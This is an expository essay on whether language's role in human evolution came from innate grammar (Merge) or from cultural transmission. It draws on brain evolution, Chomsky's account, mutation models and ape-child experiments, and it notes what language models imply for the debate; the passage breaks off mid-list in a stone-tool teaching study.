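# Language models and the evolutionary role of language: innate grammar or cultural transmission

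## Background: two questions about language and why language models bear on them

Humans are the only living species with language and the only one that has built a technological civilisation. Research on the evolutionary role of language asks whether and how the first fact explains the second. Two accounts dominate. The innate account holds that an inborn capacity for grammar made general thought possible. The cultural account holds that language mattered mainly because it let people pass on what they knew, which allowed cumulative culture, the build-up of knowledge and skill over generations beyond what one individual could invent alone. Language models, the neural networks behind systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, have given both camps a new kind of evidence because they start without any grammar and become fluent.

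### Similar brains, different histories

The puzzle is sharpest when we compare humans with chimpanzees. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, according to *Emerging brain organoids*, a review of laboratory-grown brain tissue. In most other respects it is an ordinary primate brain. Its total number of neurons is unusual, but *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that it has the mass expected for that number and a normal share of those neurons in the cortex.

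According to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, skull capacity rose gradually over some three million years, from about 450 cubic centimetres in *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, to between 1,350 and 1,500 in *Homo sapiens*. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, found that most of the growth happened within species rather than in jumps between them. Brain size alone is a poor explanation anyway. Neanderthals had brains as large as ours, while *Homo floresiensis*, a metre-tall species from Indonesia, made sophisticated tools with a brain of about 430 cubic centimetres.

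Wiring is a better candidate, though researchers disagree about how much it differs between humans and chimpanzees. The arcuate fascicle is the main bundle of fibres linking the brain's language areas. Its branch into the middle temporal gyrus, a strip on the side of the brain, helps people connect words with meanings and build phrases, and neuroscientists long thought that only humans had it. Becker, Eichner and colleagues (2025), in *Long arcuate fascicle in wild and captive chimpanzees*, scanned the brains of 20 dead chimpanzees at very high resolution and detected the branch in all of them. It was weak, however. In the chimpanzees' left hemisphere, the neighbouring branch, which handles sound, was about 14 times stronger, whereas in humans the meaning branch is about six times stronger than the sound branch. Chauvel, Uszynski and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary signatures in deep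 white matter architecture*, still describe the bundle's reach into the temporal lobe as absent in chimpanzees, but their scans of living animals were much coarser and could easily have missed a faint connection. *Connectivity Profile and Function of Uniquely Human Cortical Areas* compared wiring across the whole cortex and found the largest difference between humans and chimpanzees in the middle temporal gyrus, not in the prefrontal cortex, which has been the focus of most debates about human uniqueness.

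### A short timeline

| Event | Years ago |
|---|---|
| Human and chimpanzee lineages split | 5.5 to 8 million (disputed) |
| Human and Neanderthal lineages split | 765,000 to 550,000 (disputed) |
| *Homo sapiens* present in Africa | more than 300,000 |
| Earliest known shell ornaments | 160,000 to 142,000 |
| Capacity for language in place, at the latest | about 135,000 (earliest date disputed) |
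| Symbolic objects become routine | about 100,000 |
| Farming begins | about 12,000 |
| Modern experimental science begins | about 400 |

Geneticists date the split between humans and chimpanzees by counting differences in DNA and dividing by an estimated rate of change, so the date depends on the rate. d'Oliveira Coelho, Anemone and colleagues (2026), in *Parting ways*, collected 202 such estimates, which ranged from 1.3 to 14 million years. When they pooled the estimates based on whole genomes, they got 8.0 million years, with almost no chance of a date under 7 million. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* instead arrived at 5.5 to 6.3 million years, but the argument about language depends little on which estimate is right.

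The date of the split between modern humans and Neanderthals matters more, because it bears on whether Neanderthals could have inherited the same capacity for language. Ancient DNA dates the last common ancestor to between 765,000 and 550,000 years ago, the range that Hublin, Lefèvre and colleagues (2026) start from in *Early hominins from Morocco basal to the Homo sapiens lineage*. Another team has since proposed a split as early as 1.38 million years ago, based on a reconstruction of a crushed skull from China, as Discover Magazine's *A Crushed Cranium From One Million Years Ago Could Transform Our Timeline* reported. The geneticist Svante Pääbo doubts that skull shape can date such splits at all, according to The Washington Post's *New look at ancient skull challenges timeline of human evolution*. The skull is too old to retain DNA, so the genetic range remains the safer estimate.

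When symbols began depends on what counts as a symbol. d'Errico and Rigaud (2026), in *The Origins of Fashion*, trace the use of ochre, a mineral pigment, back 400,000 years, but some of that ochre may have served as glue or insect repellent. They date the first shell ornaments to about 160,000 years ago in North Africa, while *Paleolithic eyed needles and the evolution of dress* gives a date of about 142,000 years ago. The engraved ochre from Blombos Cave in South Africa is 75,000 to 100,000 years old, and *Palaeoproteomic investigation of archaeological sediments associated with ochre use* calls even this ochre only "arguably" symbolic. Neanderthals may have used symbols too. d'Errico, Mauran and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence for symbolic use of ochre by Micoquian Neanderthals in Crimea*, examined 16 pieces of ochre from Crimea and mainland Ukraine and found deliberate grinding and scoring.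 If Neanderthals did use symbols, and symbols require full language, then the abilities needed for language either predate the split between Neanderthals and modern humans or evolved twice.

Speech leaves no fossils, so language can only be dated indirectly. *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population* (2025) dates the capacity for language from the family tree of living people. Every human population has full language, so the capacity must be older than the first split between populations that survive today. The paper compares 15 genetic studies and puts that split at about 135,000 years ago, give or take 20,000. This is the latest possible date for the capacity, assuming it did not spread by interbreeding after the split. In *What enables human language?* (2025), Arnon, Carmel and colleagues think that the components of language took shape over hundreds of thousands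 of years, perhaps millions.

Farming began only about 12,000 years ago, after which people invented it separately in about a dozen places, as *Homo sapiens, industrialisation and the environmental mismatch hypothesis* describes. By that count, humans could speak for more than 120,000 years before farming began, so whatever inborn change made language possible did not quickly produce civilisation. This delay is only weak evidence for the cultural account, because a capacity can be necessary without being sufficient, and climate also played a part. *The Natufian Epipalaeolithic and Pre-Pottery Neolithic in the desert of northern Arabia* links the first farming, in the Fertile Crescent of the Middle East, to moist conditions and good soils as the last ice age ended.

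### Where grammar comes from, and what language did

The debate often conflates two questions. The question of origin is whether a child's grammar comes mainly from genes or from learning. The question of role is whether language gave humans a new way of thinking or a way to share their thoughts. Answering one does not settle the other, and all four combinations of answers have serious defenders.

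| | Language as a new way of thinking | Language as a channel for sharing |
|---|---|---|
| **Grammar mostly inborn** | Noam Chomsky | Steven Pinker |
| **Grammar mostly learned** | Gary Lupyan | Steven Piantadosi |

Chomsky, the linguist who made inborn grammar a central idea of the field, holds that language first served thought and only later communication. He takes its core to be Merge, an operation that joins two elements into a set and can apply again to its own output. Pinker, a psychologist, agrees that children are born with a language faculty but disagrees about its purpose. He and Paul Bloom argued in 1990 that the faculty evolved step by step through natural selection, much as the eye did, because it helped our ancestors communicate. Chomsky, by contrast, thinks the decisive change was sudden.

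Piantadosi, a cognitive scientist, rejects inborn grammar and cites language models as evidence. Piantadosi, Evelina Fedorenko and Edward Gibson also argued in 2024 that language is mainly a tool for communication. They based this partly on brain scans showing that the areas that respond to sentences show little activity while people do arithmetic or work out what someone else believes.

Gary Lupyan, Hunter Gentry and Martin Zettersten (2026) hold the remaining position in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?*, that people learn language without special machinery and that learning it changes how they think. Number words are their clearest example. Hardly anyone could invent a system of number words on their own, but a child can learn one. People who lack such words struggle to keep track of exact quantities, even when they live among people who count.

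The table separates the positions more neatly than the debate does. In Lupyan's view, words change thought because earlier generations recorded their discoveries in the vocabulary, so people acquire new ways of thinking through communication. Arnon and colleagues reject the choice between genes and learning because no infant develops a fully structured language in isolation, and other species may lack the biology that would let a language develop among them. They also call it untenable to explain language by any one cause, such as a single mutation. It is still useful to keep the two questions separate, because showing that grammar is learnable does not show what language did for thought.

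### How a language model learns

A language model begins as a large network of adjustable numbers, called weights, set at random. Developers feed it text in small pieces, each a word or part of a word. At every step, the network assigns a probability to each piece that might come next. The training program then calculates a penalty of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the piece that actually follows. The penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The program then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this process over an enormous body of text.

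As Lupyan and colleagues point out, a network can learn that "morning" often follows "Good" from little more than a record of which words tend to appear side by side. But it is hard to reliably predict the number at the end of a worked sum without something that does the job of arithmetic. Most current models use a design called the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism lets the network draw on relevant earlier words when it makes each prediction. After training a model to predict words, developers usually train it further on examples of tasks done well and on problems where the program rewards correct answers.

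Nobody writes nouns, verbs or sentence structure into the network. Lupyan and colleagues note that the same transformer design also works for classifying images. Like every learner, the network has an inductive bias, meaning a tendency to favor some patterns over others before it is trained on any data, but this bias is not a grammar.

Language models bear on the question of origin because some linguists have argued that no system could learn a language without machinery built for that purpose. A model that learns one without it refutes the claim in that strong form, but does not show that children learn the same way. Models train on orders of magnitude more language than any person hears, and a child might need innate help to learn from so little.

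The evidence on language's role is harder to interpret, because human text contains both grammar and a vast store of what people have found out. A model might be able to diagnose an illness because it has mastered language or because it has absorbed a great many medical books. To separate these explanations more cleanly, Lupyan and colleagues suggest comparing networks trained on language with networks trained only on other kinds of data. They predict that the networks trained without language could match the intelligence of animals but would struggle with analogies or with reasoning about other minds.

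### Thresholds and takeoff

A threshold, in this debate, is a point past which a small further change in a system greatly increases what it can do. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* uses the standard illustration, nuclear fission. (It is part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect advanced AI to be catastrophic.) In a lump of uranium, each free neutron can split an atom and release more neutrons. If each one leads on average to *k* new ones, *N* neutrons become *N* × *k*ⁿ after *n* rounds. Starting with a million neutrons, a thousand rounds would leave about 43 if *k* is 0.99 and about 21 billion if *k* is 1.01. The physics is the same in both cases, and someone adding uranium bit by bit would notice nothing special about the last piece until the reaction ran away.

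Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that something similar happened in human evolution, where brains grew gradually and abilities then improved rapidly. They do not claim to know what caused the rapid improvement. It may have been communication, the grasp of abstract ideas that made communication worth having, or several abilities that had to mature together.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, or the speed at which this happens. If an inborn grammar opened the way to general thought in a single step, AI may have a comparable step ahead of it, and forecasters should take seriously the chance of a sudden takeoff. If language mattered mainly because it let knowledge accumulate, then models trained on human text have already absorbed much of what set humans apart, and the human example is weaker evidence that a sudden takeoff is coming.

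## The innate account: grammar as the source of general thought

On the innate account, humans can think about anything because a single operation, Merge, lets them combine concepts without limit. *How Could Language Have Evolved?* (2014), by the neurobiologist Johan Bolhuis, the palaeoanthropologist Ian Tattersall, the computer scientist Robert Berwick and Chomsky, gives a compact version of this account. It defines language as a system of computation in the mind and argues that Merge was the key step in the evolution of language.

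### How Merge builds a sentence

To build "boys ate the apples", Merge first joins "the" and "apples" into the set {the, apples}. It then joins this set, as a single item, to "ate", which gives {ate, {the, apples}}. Joining the result to "boys" gives {boys, {ate, {the, apples}}}. Sentences can keep growing in this way without limit. "Boys ate the apples" can become part of "Mary thinks that boys ate the apples", which can become part of "John doubts that Mary thinks that boys ate the apples". A finite vocabulary and one rule therefore yield infinitely many sentences.

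Sets have no order, so {the, apples} and {apples, the} are the same object, but grouping matters, because {ate, {the, apples}} is not the same as {{ate, the}, apples}. *Frege in the Flesh* (Murphy, 2026), a recent defence of the account, lists both among the defining algebraic properties of Merge. For *n* different words, each used once, there are 1 × 3 × 5 × … × (2*n* − 3) possible groupings, which is 3 for three words, 15 for four and more than 34 million for ten. Most would be nonsense, but where two make sense, the grouping decides the meaning. *A bounded hierarchy framework for the evolution of syntax* (Palazzolo, 2025) gives the example "Emma saw the pirate with binoculars". The pirate has the binoculars if "with binoculars" joins "the pirate", and Emma has them if it joins "saw the pirate".

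Merge also explains what linguists call displacement. In "Guess what boys eat", we hear "what" before "boys" but understand it as the thing eaten. Merge first builds {boys, {eat, what}}, just as it would build {boys, {eat, apples}}. It then joins "what", which is already inside this set, to the whole set, giving {what, {boys, {eat, what}}}. The outer copy marks the question and the inner copy shows what the question is about, so the meaning is roughly "for which *x* do boys eat *x*?" Speakers normally pronounce only the outer copy. In *Minimal Computation and the Architecture of Language*, Chomsky (2016) calls the operation external Merge when the two items are separate and internal Merge when one is part of the other. On his account, displacement needs no rule of its own, because Merge allows it unless a rule is added to block it.

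Grammar also follows the grouping of words, even where a rule based on word order would be simpler. In "Instinctively, birds that fly swim", "instinctively" modifies "swim", although "fly" is nearer, because "fly" sits deeper in the structure, inside the phrase "birds that fly". Chomsky argues that children never try a rule based on the nearest word because Merge gives them no word order.

### Why thought comes first

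*Crossing the Rubicon* explains that Chomsky separates an internal language, which is part of thought itself, from "externalization", the conversion of thoughts into speech, sign or writing. On this view, externalization accounts for nearly all the differences between languages, so the claim that language is an instrument of thought does not mean that people think in English or Japanese.

The main argument is that the design of language favors simple computation over easy communication, which Chomsky thinks is true wherever the two conflict. For example, leaving the second "what" unpronounced saves the speaker effort, but the listener has to work out where the word belongs. Word order also supports the argument. We have to put words in order because we cannot say several at once, but the order does not affect how the mind interprets a verb and its object. Bolhuis and colleagues add that language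 does not depend on any one channel, since people can sign it and apparently even convey it by touch.

MIT's *What is true for bones*, an excerpt from Berwick and Chomsky's 2016 book *Why Only Us*, also asserts that most use of language is internal. This is the weakest of the arguments, because the inner speech people notice comes in the words of a particular language, in order, so it has already passed through part of what Chomsky calls externalization. The design argument is better but not decisive, because displacement also helps listeners, who know at once that a question is coming when the question word is at the front. Brain scans and studies of people who have lost their language provide more direct evidence.

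Chomsky suggests that a small rewiring of the brain gave one individual Merge, and that this person was then "uniquely capable of thought", including reflection, planning and inference without any fixed limit. He adds that arithmetic may be a by-product. *Wandering tales* quotes a passage in which he calls this individual Prometheus. One advantage of this scenario over an origin in communication is that the first person with the new capacity would have benefited immediately, even with nobody to talk to.

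Murphy argues that grammar does more than express ready-made thoughts. In "I wished our king wasn't our king", the thought depends on the different roles that grammar gives the two uses of "our king". Murphy also points out that monkeys and apes do much better at some tests of relational reasoning after training with symbols, which suggests that symbols change the form of the problem as well as easing the load on memory. But those animals gained symbols without gaining Merge, so the finding supports the importance of symbols more than that of grammar.

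### The case for a recent and sudden origin

In 2014, Bolhuis and colleagues used symbolic objects to date the origin of language to between 70,000 and 100,000 years ago. They excluded stone tools because people can learn to make them by imitation, and relied instead on pierced shell beads from about 100,000 years ago and the engraved plaques of Blombos Cave, which they dated to about 80,000 years ago. People with modern anatomy, including a vocal tract suited to speech, had by then existed for some 100,000 years. Because technology began to change faster only after symbolic objects appeared, they inferred that something had released a latent ability, and that language was the most likely trigger.

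Bolhuis and colleagues also argue that the capacity for language is uniform across human populations. A child from England who grows up in northern Alaska will learn the local Eskimo-Aleut language as easily as any other child there. Populations differ in skin colour and in whether adults can digest milk, but there is no confirmed difference in children's ability to learn a first language. Bolhuis and colleagues conclude that the faculty has not changed since it emerged, and they take this as a sign that it emerged recently and rapidly.

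The last argument is that Merge has no halfway form. Chomsky compares it to counting. A creature that can count to four, or to a million, is no closer to an unlimited number system than one that stops at one. Likewise, he argues, a grammatical rule either applies to its own output without limit or does not. Merge also eases the problem of limited time by replacing many inborn rules with one. *Human language evolution* explains that earlier versions of Chomsky's theory gave children far too many such rules to have evolved in 100,000 or 200,000 years.

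The dates now look too late, because they fall after both the first shell ornaments and the first split between surviving populations. Berwick and Chomsky have since moved the origin of language back to between 300,000 and 200,000 years ago in *The Siege of Paris*, an essay in Inference that answers one of their critics. They note there that the San people of southern Africa became genetically separate between 200,000 and 125,000 years ago.

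This revision saves the uniformity argument but weakens the argument based on symbolic objects. If Merge is at least 200,000 years old, it appeared some 100,000 years before symbolic objects became routine, so their spread cannot date its origin. Uniformity shows only that the language faculty was complete before populations split, not how long it took to evolve. The account also risks circularity. Chomsky infers from the sudden origin of language that its core must be simple, while Bolhuis and colleagues treat the simplicity of Merge as support for a sudden origin. The two ideas are compatible, but neither is independent evidence for the other.

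### Two relatives of the account

Elizabeth Spelke, a developmental psychologist, agrees that language made human thought distinctive but gives it a different role. Spelke (2024), in *Précis of What Babies Know*, argues that infants have at least six inborn systems of "core knowledge", for places, objects, agents, social beings, number and geometry. Other animals share these systems, as far as anyone has tested. For instance, newborn babies and newly hatched chicks perceive a moving rod as one object when something hides its middle. According to Spelke (2013), humans differ because they use symbols, and above all language, to combine the outputs of these separate systems.

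Number is the best-developed example. One inborn system represents the approximate size of a set, well enough to tell ten dots from twenty without counting, but not ten from eleven. Other systems represent individual objects as members of kinds, such as cups or dogs. None of these systems contains the idea of exactly seven. *Core Knowledge Language and Number* (2017) proposes that children reach that idea by combining them, and that doing so depends on learning and using a language. Chomsky, by contrast, suspects that arithmetic may come from the recursive operation itself.

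Spelke's account therefore needs no single moment at which general thought appeared. Each child builds new concepts over several years by combining core knowledge while learning a particular language. That brings Spelke close to Lupyan's view that words change how people think, although Spelke still holds that the language faculty is inborn. In *More than language is needed to represent and combine different core knowledge*, Krøjgaard, Sonne and Kingo (2024) question Spelke's central claim that language is the medium for combining this knowledge.

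The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene also departs from Chomsky, but differently. *Symbols and mental programs* (Dehaene, Al Roumi and colleagues, 2022) proposes that humans have an inborn capacity to combine symbols into nested structures, and that spoken language is only one of its uses. On this view, mathematics, music and the perception of shapes each have their own internal "language", with its own basic symbols and brain circuits.

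An experiment by Dehaene and colleagues shows what such a language might do. People watched a sequence of eight positions on an octagon and tried to reproduce it. When the sequence had no pattern, they made errors more than half the time. They did far better with zigzags, squares and other regular patterns, as did preschool children and Mundurucu speakers in the Amazon with little or no schooling. The researchers wrote a small formal language with instructions such as "rotate", "reflect" and "repeat". A zigzag needs only a short program, which reflects across the octagon, moves one step along, and does this four times. The length of the shortest program for a sequence predicted how hard it was to remember.

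If Dehaene and his co-authors are right, grammar is not the source of these other abilities, because each uses a separate circuit. The capacity for structured thought may also be much older than our species. They note that *Homo erectus* scratched zigzags on a shell in Java about 540,000 years ago, and that monkeys and apes given pencils never draw such patterns. One shell is weak evidence, but it fits poorly with the idea that structured thought first appeared in *Homo sapiens*.

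### Could Merge have evolved in stages?

Martins and Boeckx (2019), in *Language evolution and complexity considerations*, argue that even if Merge has no halfway form, it need not have arisen in one mutation. They use the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes, the procedure it follows, and the physical machinery that carries it out. Merge is simple as a description of what the mind computes, but this doesn't show that the brain circuits behind it are simple, let alone that one mutation could produce them. A halfway form of walking on two legs is also hard to picture, but nobody concludes that a single mutation produced it. Martins and Boeckx know of no case in which one mutation created a new behaviour.

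They also suggest that External Merge might have come first, allowing nested links between words, as in "the cat the dog chased escaped", where "the dog chased" sits inside "the cat escaped". Internal Merge might have come later, allowing links that cross, as in Swiss German. In the standard mathematical ranking of grammars, crossing links require a more powerful system than nested ones.

Berwick and Chomsky (2019), in *All or nothing*, reply that this sequence gets the complexity backwards. Plain Merge forms a set of two items. External Merge also requires that the items be separate, and internal Merge also requires that one be part of the other. A species that evolved both restricted forms would need a further step to reach the unrestricted one. They also object that the ranking of grammars applies to ordered strings of words, whereas Merge builds unordered sets. Finally, they argue that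 internal Merge produces nested links too, even in a sentence as simple as "where are you going".

The reply seriously weakens the case for this particular sequence, but Berwick and Chomsky concede in it that the simplicity of an operation does not show how many evolutionary steps produced it, and say they never claimed otherwise. Yet they argue against external Merge as a first stage because its definition contains an extra clause, so they are again inferring what could have evolved from how simple it is to define. An ability to join separate words but not to reuse part of a phrase may take longer to define and still be easier to evolve.

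Others have proposed different stages. *Minimalism in the Light of Biology* treats joining items in pairs, unlimited repetition and displacement as separate properties that Chomsky combines under one term. Palazzolo suggests that nested structure came first and unlimited depth later. Chimpanzees fishing for termites skip making a hole if one already exists, and can stop to change tools and then resume, which suggests that they organise their actions into goals and subgoals. But Kanzi, a bonobo who understood a good deal of English, had trouble with requests such as "Fetch the tomato and the oil", which require the listener to group two nouns.

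Defenders of Merge answer that a limited ability is different in kind from an unlimited one. They agree that human speech is limited too, but only by memory and attention. Palazzolo calls this a double standard because it compares what humans could do with unlimited memory to what animals do with the memory they have. Natural selection can act only on the sentences and thoughts that a creature actually produces. An ancestor who could nest phrases two or three deep would have had much of the benefit of unlimited nesting.

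An example in *The Siege of Paris* also supports this point, although Berwick and Chomsky use it to show that a slight rewiring can have large effects. They describe a chain of four memory cells that passes information in one direction. A few extra connections turn it into a stack, which returns the most recently stored item first. A processor needs a stack to handle nested phrases. But a four-cell stack holds only four items, so even if the rewiring happens in one step, the depth of nesting increases only as cells are added.

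### How likely is a single mutation?

de Boer, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language*, tested a different argument from *Why Only Us*, that there was too little time for several mutations. They accepted its assumptions: a window of about 100,000 years, a breeding population of at most about 15,000, and a mutation that helped its first carrier regardless of how many others had it. They then calculated how often a mutation of a given size occurs and how likely it is to spread to everyone.

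They measured the size of a mutation's effect by *s*, the advantage in number of offspring, so a carrier with *s* = 1 leaves twice as many as other people. Their formula for the chance that a single new mutation spreads to the whole population is close to 1 − e^(−2*s*/(2 + *s*)). The chance that a helpful mutation has an effect of at least *s* is e^(−30*s*). They based the figure of 30 on experiments with viruses and chose it to err toward making large mutations likely. These formulas give the following values.

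| Advantage (*s*) | Chance that a helpful mutation is at least this large | Chance that a mutation of this size spreads to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 20 | 9% |
| 0.3 | 1 in 8,100 | 23% |
| 1 | 1 in 10 trillion | 49% |

A giant mutation is about five times as likely to spread as one with an advantage of 0.1, but this cannot make up for its rarity. de Boer and colleagues also simulated populations that accumulated mutations until the total advantage reached 1. This took several steps, and nearly every run included at least one fairly large step, between 0.1 and 0.4.

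In the model, several mutations can spread at once, so lack of time is no longer an argument for a single mutation. But the model does not refute the single-mutation theory, because it assumes that smaller changes can add up to the same advantage, which Berwick and Chomsky deny. That assumption would fail if a partial form of Merge were useless. The virus data are also weak evidence about human brains. The case for a single-step origin therefore depends almost entirely on the claim that no partial form of Merge could have been useful, and that claim is weakly supported.

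The model supports Chomsky on one point. A mutation is much less likely to spread when it helps only those who can use it with others, as a purely communicative mutation would. A private benefit to thought would have made it easier for the mutation to start spreading, whether or not that was its only benefit.

### What the account predicts for machines

Chomsky's scenario about human ancestors has implications for AI. If Merge is what makes reflection, planning and inference open-ended, a machine without it should fail on problems that require new combinations of ideas, however well it handles familiar ones. More training data should not fix this failure. A machine that gains Merge should improve quickly and in many areas at once, because they would all use the same operation.

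Supporters of the account have already applied the first half of this to language models. Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues argue in *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) that such models analyse "flattened" strings of words and do not build the nested structures that determine meaning. They conclude that the models, in their current probabilistic form, can never be the kind of system that human language is. Murphy likewise maintains that even the most advanced models miss some of the most basic parts of how grammar builds meaning.

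The second half is harder to test. A few lines of code can implement Merge by itself, forming sets and nesting them, but the resulting program does not think. On the full account, Merge must also operate on concepts and connect to the systems that interpret them. Chomsky regards the origin of those basic concepts as a mystery, perhaps a permanent one. Until someone specifies what they are, a supporter can explain any machine that has Merge but lacks general ability by saying that it lacked the concepts.

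If Spelke is right, a machine would need something like core knowledge of objects, places and agents before language could help it much, and its general ability would grow as it learned to combine that knowledge. On Dehaene's view, a machine could master grammar and remain poor at geometry, because handling nested symbols in one area need not bring competence in another. Neither view gives much reason to expect grammar alone to produce a sudden jump in general ability.

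How language models bear on Chomsky's version depends on whether they have acquired an equivalent of Merge. If they have not, any open-ended thinking they do is evidence against the account. If they have, Merge may still be the source of general thought, but a learner can acquire it from text without inheriting it.

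## The cultural account: language as a channel for accumulated knowledge

The developmental psychologist Michael Tomasello, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, and the psychologist Cecilia Heyes have developed the best-known versions of the idea that language mattered mainly as a way to pass on knowledge. They agree that cumulative culture set humans apart but disagree about how much specialized ability for social learning people inherit genetically.

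### The ratchet

Tomasello compares the way human skills improve to a ratchet, which lets a wheel turn forwards but stops it slipping back. Someone makes a better tool, others copy it accurately, and the next inventor starts from the improved version. *Young children copy cumulative technological design in the absence of action information* describes this "ratchet effect" as one of the key characteristics that set us apart from other animals.

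Cumulative culture needs both invention and faithful copying, and faithful copying seems to be rarer. Chimpanzees, killer whales and some fish learn techniques by watching others, and some animals also invent new ones. But the faithful transmission of complex skills seems rare outside our species, according to *Conditions under which faithful cultural transmission through teaching promotes cumulative cultural evolution*. A learner who copies poorly has to reinvent much of the skill, and *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit* points out that the time and effort this takes limit how much knowledge a culture can hold.

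Tomasello attributes accurate copying to shared intentionality, his term for the ability and motivation to share goals and attention with others. A toddler who sees an adult point at a cup understands that the adult is trying to tell her something about it. He argues that humans evolved these skills as they came to depend on cooperation, and that children use them to learn nearly everything else, including language.

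### The collective brain

Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart?*, describe people who learn from one another as a "collective brain". New ideas mostly recombine old ones, so they tend to appear once the old ones have spread. This would explain why calculus, the telephone and natural selection each occurred to several people independently.

A larger group has more ideas and is less likely to lose a rare skill by chance. More contact between people also helps, up to a point. Henrich and Muthukrishna argue that a very well-connected population can settle on one solution before anyone has had time to develop a better one, and they use electric cars as an example. In 1900, over a third of the cars made in the United States were electric, but the Model T, launched in 1908, beat them on price and range, and electric cars largely vanished from American roads for a century.

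They also cite an analysis of US patents from 1880 to 1940 by Winkler and colleagues. People in more populous counties produced more patents per head, and the effect was stronger where surnames, a rough measure of cultural background, were more varied. People with the same surname also patented more when they lived in more diverse counties. Inventive people may have moved to such places, so the researchers also studied immigration that famines and railway routes had steered to particular counties.

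On this view, even individual intelligence is partly a product of the group, because people think with tools that earlier generations developed, such as counting systems and fractions. Henrich and Muthukrishna argue that human brains grew over the past two million years mainly for learning from others, not for solving problems alone.

### Cognitive gadgets

Heyes (2019), in *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets*, takes the cultural account furthest, arguing that culture supplies the mechanisms of thought as well as its contents. Reading is the clearest example. Literate people have specialised brain mechanisms for turning print into speech and meaning, but writing is only 5,000 to 6,000 years old, which is too recent for natural selection to have produced them. People build these mechanisms in childhood, using general learning abilities and much help from others. Heyes calls such mechanisms cognitive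 gadgets and thinks that imitation, language and the ability to work out what others are thinking are gadgets too.

In this account, genes supply only a "starter kit" much like a chimpanzee's. Natural selection made humans friendlier and more attentive to one another, and strengthened their general powers of learning and self-control. Newborns, for instance, turn their heads further to follow three dark blobs arranged like a face than the same blobs upside down, and suck harder to hear speech than to hear similar artificial sounds. Heyes argues that these "Small Ordinary" changes let children acquire "Big Special" abilities from the people around them.

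To tell whether an ability comes from genes or culture, Heyes asks whether a child's surroundings contain enough information to explain it. If they don't, genes probably supply the rest, as Chomsky argues about grammar in his poverty of the stimulus argument. If they do, and the ability varies with the child's culture, the child probably learned it. Literacy clearly meets both conditions, but this shows only that culture can build a new mental mechanism, not that it built imitation or language. Children usually need years of lessons to learn to read, but they learn to talk with far less instruction.

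### What genes contribute

The three versions differ on what genes contribute. Tomasello thinks that genes supply specialised skills for sharing attention and goals, while Heyes thinks that they only adjusted abilities our ancestors already had. Henrich stands between them, because he thinks that genes and culture changed together. In his account, a growing stock of useful knowledge favoured bigger brains and longer childhoods, which let people learn still more. Heyes partly agrees with him. In *The swashbuckling anthropologist*, Clarke and Heyes (2016) endorse Henrich's general view that the products of cumulative culture, rather than the rationality of individuals, explain human success.

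*If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* describes a more specific theory, by the psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely, that humans evolved a "natural pedagogy". In this theory, teachers signal that they are about to show something important ("Look at what I am doing with this stick!"), and learners attend to the parts that matter. This would help most with techniques whose workings are hard to see.

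Some of the dispute may be about timing. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* suggests that joint attention, social tolerance and sophisticated language were early improvements in transmission, produced by genetic evolution or by genes and culture together. It suggests that simpler steps, general principles and much of formal teaching came later and were cultural. If so, Heyes's theory fits the recent history of transmission better than its beginning.

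### Toddlers against apes

Herrmann, Call, Tomasello and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested whether humans start with better general intelligence or with better social skills. They gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children could talk but were years away from school. The apes lived in African and Indonesian sanctuaries, where humans had cared for them. Each participant spent three to five hours on the tasks over several days.

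Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward, comparing quantities, and using a tool. Six concerned other individuals, such as following someone's gaze, understanding a hint, or solving a problem after watching a demonstration. The table gives the proportion of correct responses.

| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
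| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Using noise to find a reward | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning a solution by watching | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Pointing to obtain a hidden reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |

The children matched the chimpanzees on physical tasks but scored about twice as high on social ones. If humans simply had more of every mental ability, the children should have done better on both. Tomasello and Moll (2010) add that performance did not point to a single factor of general intelligence.

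The social result depends heavily on learning by watching, which makes up a third of the social score but which the researchers tested with only three problems. Without it, the gap between children and chimpanzees would shrink from 38 percentage points to about 20, which is still large. The children also did better than the apes at three of the four tasks about physical causes, so Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that humans may instead differ in their general grasp of hidden causes, with other people's thoughts as a special case.

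The experiment cannot show whether Tomasello or Heyes is right. By two and a half, a child has spent thousands of hours with people who talk, point and demonstrate, and the children in the study had been using language for about a year. They might have inherited their social skills or learned them. To find out which, researchers would need to test younger children, or children with very different upbringings.

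### Learning to make stone tools

Herrmann and colleagues compared learners but did not test what language adds. Morgan, Uomini and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Experimental evidence for the co-evolution of hominin tool-making teaching and language*, using Oldowan tools, the oldest well-documented human technology. Our ancestors began making these sharp flakes at least 2.5 million years ago by knocking them off a stone core with a hammerstone. The toolmaker has to hit near the edge of the core, at a suitable angle.

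The researchers taught 184 students at the University of St Andrews in chains. A trained experimenter taught the first student, who taught the second, and so on, for up to five people in some chains and ten in others. Each student had five minutes to learn and then made as many good flakes as possible from one core. They earned between £10 and £20, depending on their results and, where teaching was allowed, on their pupils' results. The researchers assigned the students at random to one of five conditions:

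- **Reverse engineering:** the learner saw only the finished flakes.
- **Imitation:** the learner also watched the tutor at work.
- **Basic teaching:** the tutor could also slow down, turn to give a clear view, or adjust the learner's grip.
- **Gestural teaching:** both could also use any gesture.
- **Verbal teaching:** both could also speak.

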